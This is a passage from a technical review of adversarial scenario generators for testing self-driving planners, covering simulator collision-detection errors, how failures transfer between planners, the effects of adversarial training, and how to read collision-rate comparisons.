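| Driving system | Collisions within 3 s | Collisions within 5 s | Share after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 8.9% | 25.2% | 65% |
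| NMP | 14.2% | 42.2% | 66% |
| PLT | 5.5% | 31.6% | 83% |
| P3 | 3.9% | 32.0% | 88% |

Most of the crashes happened more than three seconds after P3 had last received sensor data. In a real car, it would have revised its plan many times by then. Some of these crashes may come from bad predictions that would also cause trouble in closed loop, but the 32.0% overstates the defect if P3 would have corrected itself in time.

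Closed-loop tests can still contain traffic that cannot react. In the simulations used to develop the SEAL and RCG generators, every vehicle except the ego vehicle and the adversary replays its recorded path, so a car behind may hit an ego vehicle that brakes early. Pal and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model.

An adversary can also react too well to the ego vehicle. When Zeng and colleagues solved for both vehicles together, the adversary adapted to the ego vehicle's response, so the ego vehicle could respond correctly and still end up behind a stationary car. The adversary also started its attack earlier and braked harder. On nuScenes, the distance between its accelerations and recorded ones rose from 0.89 to 1.33 m/s².

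Chasing made the attacks stranger, but every chasing attack that passed the generator's own acceptance test was still avoidable, so a filter that checks for avoidability would not remove them. An engineer can detect chasing by rerunning the adversary against an ego vehicle that keeps its original speed and path. If the adversary then behaves very differently, its attack was largely a response to the planner's attempt to escape.

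### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can miss collisions or report false ones. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for missed collisions in CARLA. Their program starts from scenes in which CARLA reports a collision and changes the behaviour of the road users in small steps. It records a missed collision when the three-dimensional boxes around two road users overlap by more than a set amount but CARLA's collision detector reports nothing.

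Fu and colleagues found collisions that CARLA's collision detector missed, and CARLA's developers confirmed all of them. In one, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over, but the detector doesn't report a collision, although it does in a nearly identical scene. Fu and colleagues also adapted DriveFuzz, an earlier testing tool, to look for the same fault, and it found 10 to 20 times fewer missed collisions. The detector missed less than 0.03% of the collisions DriveFuzz produced, so the fault may be rare in ordinary testing.

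Missed collisions make a planner look safer than it is. They could do more harm in training, because a planner that learns by avoiding reported collisions could learn to have unreported ones, such as clipping a bicycle at the angle the detector misses.

The boxes can also cause the opposite error, because a box covers the corners that a car's rounded body leaves empty. Two boxes can therefore overlap slightly when the cars have narrowly missed each other. Fu and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a minimum overlap.

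False failures are easy to measure when recorded drives are available, because the engineer can replay the human driver's path in the simulator. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for 100 difficult recorded scenes. One replay ended in a crash and two ended off the road, although neither had happened in the real drives. *SEAL* attributes such failures to the limits of re-simulation. A 3% error rate hardly matters for a planner that fails in 60% of the scenes, but it would matter a great deal for one that fails in 4%.

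Simulated sensor data add another source of error. AdvSim removes the adversary's original laser returns from a recording, fills the hole with simulated background and inserts simulated returns at the new position. In the altered scenes, NMP's score for detecting vehicles fell from 81.7 to 72.7, and PLT's fell from 83.5 to 75.2. The adversary may have blocked the view of other vehicles, which is a real hazard, or the systems may have struggled with the artificial returns. An engineer could separate the two by re-rendering the adversary in its original position, since any drop in the score would then come from the rendering.

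### Small changes and different planners

A search that runs a planner hundreds of times can also find crashes that happen by chance. Suppose a planner has a random glitch that causes a crash in one run in 1,000, whatever the other cars do. A search of 75 trials, the number AdvSim uses with Bayesian optimisation, has a 7% chance of hitting the glitch at least once, and a search of 1,600 trials, as in AdvSim's genetic algorithm, has an 80% chance. If the search hits the glitch, it returns that scene as its best result, although the adversary's behaviour did not cause the crash.

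Rerunning a scene with small changes can show whether a crash was a fluke. An engineer could run 20 versions, varying the gap by half a metre, the adversary's speed by 0.5 m/s and the start of the attack by 0.1 seconds. A glitch that causes a crash in one run in 1,000 would cause 0.02 crashes on average across the 20 versions, while a planner that brakes too late for cut-ins might crash in 15 of them. Zeng and colleagues ran each learned planner four times in every scene, which averages out some of the planner's randomness but doesn't test small changes to the scene. The rise in failures as the attacks get harder is better evidence of real defects, because a glitch would be equally common in the mild and hard versions.

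Another check is to give the same scene to a different planner. Wang and colleagues built scenes against each of their four driving systems and then tested all four on them:

| Scenes built against | IL crashes | NMP crashes | PLT crashes | P3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
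| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

When scenes built against one planner are run on another, the collision rate means little until we subtract the rate for the unaltered scenes. PLT crashes in 14.5% of the scenes built against NMP, but it already crashed in 12.1% of the originals, so the attack adds only 2.4 percentage points. Scenes built against IL are easier for PLT and P3 than the originals, perhaps because the attack moved a car out of a position that was difficult for them.

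Scenes built against P3 transfer best to the other three systems, raising their collision rates by 6.0 to 10.1 points, compared with 23.5 points for P3 itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to P3 being the most robust of the four, so scenes that defeat it tend to be difficult for the others too.

A failure that doesn't transfer to other planners can still be a real defect. An engineer who works on NMP wants to find NMP's faults, including those that no other system shares. A crash that happens to every planner may be less useful, because it may have been unavoidable. NMP crashed in 42.2% of the scenes built against it, while P3 crashed in 14.0% of the same scenes. P3 therefore avoided a collision in at least two thirds of the scenes in which NMP crashed, and it did so without information about the adversary's future path, which shows that those crashes were avoidable.

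### Does training on generated scenes help with real ones?

A planner that trains on generated attacks should handle dangerous situations on real roads better if the attacks reveal real weaknesses, but it may only learn to beat the generator if the weaknesses are artifacts. Stoler and colleagues therefore object to testing planners only on new scenes from the generator used to train them. They tested planners on 100 recorded Waymo scenes in which the interacting vehicles ranked in the top 20% for risk and which the human drivers all got through.

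Their planners learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, some with an adversary and some without. The later RCG study by Stoler and colleagues used the same kind of test. Each figure below is the share of hard recorded scenes in which the planner reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The SEAL figures are averages over the middle half of four training runs, and the RCG figures are averages over all four.

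| Adversary in training | SEAL study | RCG study | Standard deviation between runs, RCG study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 29.0% | 4.9 |
| GOOSE | 19% | 23.0% | 8.2 |
| CAT | 24% | 29.5% | 10.7 |
| CAT with RCG | – | 33.2% | 4.5 |
| SEAL | 38% | 36.5% | 10.2 |
| SEAL with RCG | – | 36.5% | 3.3 |

Training against an adversary does not always help. GOOSE made the planners worse in both studies, and CAT either made little difference or made them worse. SEAL helped in both, but its 7.5-point lead over no adversary in the RCG study is only about 1.3 standard errors, based on four runs. With RCG added, the lead is the same size but about 2.5 standard errors, because the runs varied less.

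All these planners are weak, since even the best fail in more than 60% of scenes that people drove through safely. A much better planner would have different faults, so training against SEAL might help it less or not at all.

The SEAL study's results for CAT show that adversarial training can teach a planner the wrong behavior. On CAT's own attacks, training against CAT reduced the planner's crash rate from 46% to 32% but raised its off-road rate from 22% to 40%. Its success rate stayed at 32%. Judged by crash rate alone, CAT would have looked like a clear improvement.

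RCG's main result is an average relative gain of 9.2% in success rate across seven sets of test scenes, five of them generated. Adding RCG to CAT and SEAL raised the success rate by an average of 4.0 points on generated scenes but only 1.6 points on recorded ones, so much of the 9.2% gain may reflect better handling of generated adversaries. This concern doesn't apply to SEAL's lead over training without an adversary, which in the RCG study was larger on both recorded sets (4.7 and 7.5 points) than on the generated sets on average (2.6 points).

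AdvSim's training experiment includes an unusually useful comparison. Wang and colleagues trained P3 in three ways and tested it on original and altered scenes.

| Training of P3 | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Extra training on hard recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Added AdvSim attacks | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Training on hard recorded scenes alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement on AdvSim's attacks that training on generated scenes did. The two methods performed almost equally on the original scenes. A developer who already has many hard recorded scenes should try those first, because their plausibility is not in doubt.

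### What the improvement costs

Rempe and colleagues tuned their rule-based planner on a mixture of ordinary scenes and STRIVE attacks. The collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in held-out attacks but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary driving. They explain that the planner uses the same settings in all situations, and that the settings chosen for attacks made it too aggressive in ordinary driving.

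The tuned planner's crashes were also more severe. In the attacks, the average relative speed at impact rose from 10.5 to 13.9 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so multiplying the collision rate by the squared average speed gives a rough measure of total harm. By this measure, harm rose by about 30% in the attacks, despite fewer crashes, and by about 85% in ordinary driving. The tuning minimised the number of collisions regardless of their speed, so it could lead to fewer but faster ones.

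They then added a second group of settings for dangerous situations and a neural network that switches between the two groups based on the last two seconds of traffic. The collision rate returned to 4.6% in ordinary driving and was 54.3% in the attacks, where the average impact speed was 10.9 m/s. This is clearly better than the single tuned group. However, the network was trained on STRIVE's scenes, so it may have learned to recognise STRIVE's style of driving rather than danger. It would need a test on recorded near-crashes, where that style is absent.

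Zeng and colleagues examined what a planner learns from an attack. They continued training Diffusion Planner on its original data plus generated scenes, each with a response for the planner to imitate. In one version, that response had to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, the time the ego vehicle would take to cover the gap to the car ahead. They also tried attacks from the rival generator that uses a hand-weighted sum.

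| Added training data | Failures, critical scenes | Failures, unaltered versions | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unaltered seeds | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Attacks with default response | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Attacks with 1.5 s headway | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| Rival's attacks with 1.5 s headway | 21.7% | 1.6% | −4.5 points |

The critical scenes came from Zeng and colleagues' own generator. The last column compares each planner with the one in the first row by the distance it covered in the unaltered versions of those scenes, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

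Changing the response reduced failures more than adding the attacks did. Adding the attacks with the default response lowered failures by 2.8 points compared with no added data, and requiring a longer headway lowered them by another 7.3. The planner mostly learned to keep its distance, which slowed its progress slightly. That is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of whether the attacks were realistic, since an engineer could teach a longer headway with ordinary traffic.

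The 2.8 points may also be too high. Zeng and colleagues chose critical scenes partly because the planner in the first row had failed or come close to the adversary in them, which biases the comparison against that planner. The comparison with unaltered seeds avoids this bias and gives a gain of 6.5 points. None of the added data changed the failure rate on 60 recorded drives from nuPlan.

### When the stronger planner does worse

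Planners may rank differently under attack than on benchmarks of ordinary driving. In September 2026, Pal and colleagues compared Diffusion Planner with their own variant of it, which combines road and traffic information differently, and reported that the planner with the better ordinary driving score was affected more by the attacks. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, progress, comfort and other aspects of driving.

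| | Diffusion Planner | Pal and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|
| Score without an adversary | 80.49 | 84.65 |
| Score under attack | 67.29 | 53.96 |
| Acceptable time to collision, without an adversary | 91% | 96% |
| Acceptable time to collision, under attack | 87% | 70% |

The attacks combined a cut-in with braking. The variant tended to brake later and less firmly. Neither planner tried to steer around the adversary. This looks like a real limitation because it appeared in cut-ins as well as braking scenes.

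The claim that the stronger planner degraded more is less secure. It rests on 25 hand-picked scenes. The researchers fixed the selection criteria beforehand but acknowledge that some selection bias is possible. The variant's collision rate under attack was only three percentage points higher than Diffusion Planner's, a difference of less than one scene in 25.

It is also doubtful that the variant was the stronger planner. Pal and colleagues ran six standard comparisons of the versions they attacked. Each planner led in three, but the variant led by less than 0.5 points each time, while Diffusion Planner led by 2.8 to 3.5. They conclude that neither planner was clearly better at that amount of training data. The results do support the narrower claim that two planners with similar ordinary scores can differ greatly under attack.

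The generator might also have given one planner an advantage. Its adversary comes from a diffusion model built much like the planners, so one planner may have predicted the adversary's behaviour more easily. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated generator would test this.

### Why a higher collision rate is not a better test

Collision rates depend on how hard the engineer lets the adversary attack. Flow Planner failed in 46% of the valid nuScenes attacks from a retuned version of the rival generator, compared with 17% of those from Zeng and colleagues' own. But the rival moved its adversaries a median of 23.7 m from their seed paths, compared with 9.4 m for Zeng and colleagues' generator. When Zeng and colleagues set their own generator to attack harder, Flow Planner's failure rate rose to a similar level, and the median distance moved in the braking scenes rose from 12.1 m to 19.1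 m. The original gap was thus largely due to different settings, and a fair comparison would match either the difficulty of the attacks or how far the adversaries are moved.

Difficulty is also a poor measure of how useful the scenes are. The planners in the SEAL study succeeded in 30% of CAT's attacks and 31% of SEAL's, so the two sets were about equally hard. Yet training against SEAL raised the success rate on hard recorded scenes to 38%, while training against CAT left it at 24%.

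Suppose generator A causes a crash in 80 of 100 seed scenes, but only half of these crashes are plausible and only 40% of the plausible ones are avoidable. It produces 16 useful failures. Generator B causes only 30 crashes, but 90% are plausible and 80% of those are avoidable, so it produces about 22 useful failures. Ranking by collision rate would still favor A, because its rate is nearly three times B's.

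For the harder cut-ins, Zeng and colleagues got 62 valid scenes from 100 attempted seeds. Flow Planner failed in 58% of those scenes, which gives about 36 useful failures per 100 attempts. The figure for Diffusion Planner is about 9. Unlike a failure rate among valid scenes, these figures account for the attempts that produced no valid scene.

Many comparisons include only the scenes where a generator succeeded. Suppose one generator succeeds in only the 20 easiest of 100 scenes, with an average peak acceleration of 1 m/s². A more capable one succeeds in the same 20, also at 1 m/s², and in 40 harder ones at 2.5 m/s². Its average over all its successes is 2 m/s², so it looks less realistic even though it did just as well on the easy scenes. Comparing only the 20 shared scenes removes this unfairness but doesn't measure how realistic the other 40 are. The comparison of STRIVE with its Bicycle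 baseline has this limitation.

It would be better to report how many of the 100 seeds yielded a valid attack within each of several limits on strangeness. In the example, both generators yield 20 attacks with a limit of about 1 m/s², and the second yields 60 with a limit of 2.5 m/s². A reader can then choose the limit that suits the test.

Realism scores need a similar precaution when a generator has optimised them. Suppose a score is the sum of a scene's true plausibility and an error, which vary independently and by the same amount across scenes. If a search picks the best-scoring of 1,000 random scenes, on average half of that scene's apparent advantage over the average scene will be error. A second score with independent errors would, on average, show only half the advantage. STRIVE's negative log-likelihood under its own traffic model is open to this objection.

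### Repeating a failure on a test track

Zeng, Rempe, Pal and their colleagues found their failures entirely in simulation, and Wang and colleagues used recordings with simulated changes. A track test would check whether a failure also occurs with real tyres, sensors and computer delays. The Mcity test by Feng, Sun and colleagues covered part of this, because the real car's braking and steering affected whether it crashed. But the other vehicles existed only as data, so the test didn't check whether the car's sensors would have detected them.

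Some generated scenes would be easy to stage. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, publishes standard tests of automatic emergency braking. Zeng and colleagues have generated valid scenes for four of the seven car-to-car scenarios in these tests. An engineer could put a soft dummy car on a moving platform and drive it along the adversary's generated path.

If the planner fails in eight of ten simulated variations but the real car avoids a collision in all ten track runs, the simulator or its settings probably caused most of the simulated failures. With only ten runs, though, the car's true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the real car also hits the dummy, the engineer can rule out a simulator error, but still has to find out whether real drivers behave like the dummy and how often.
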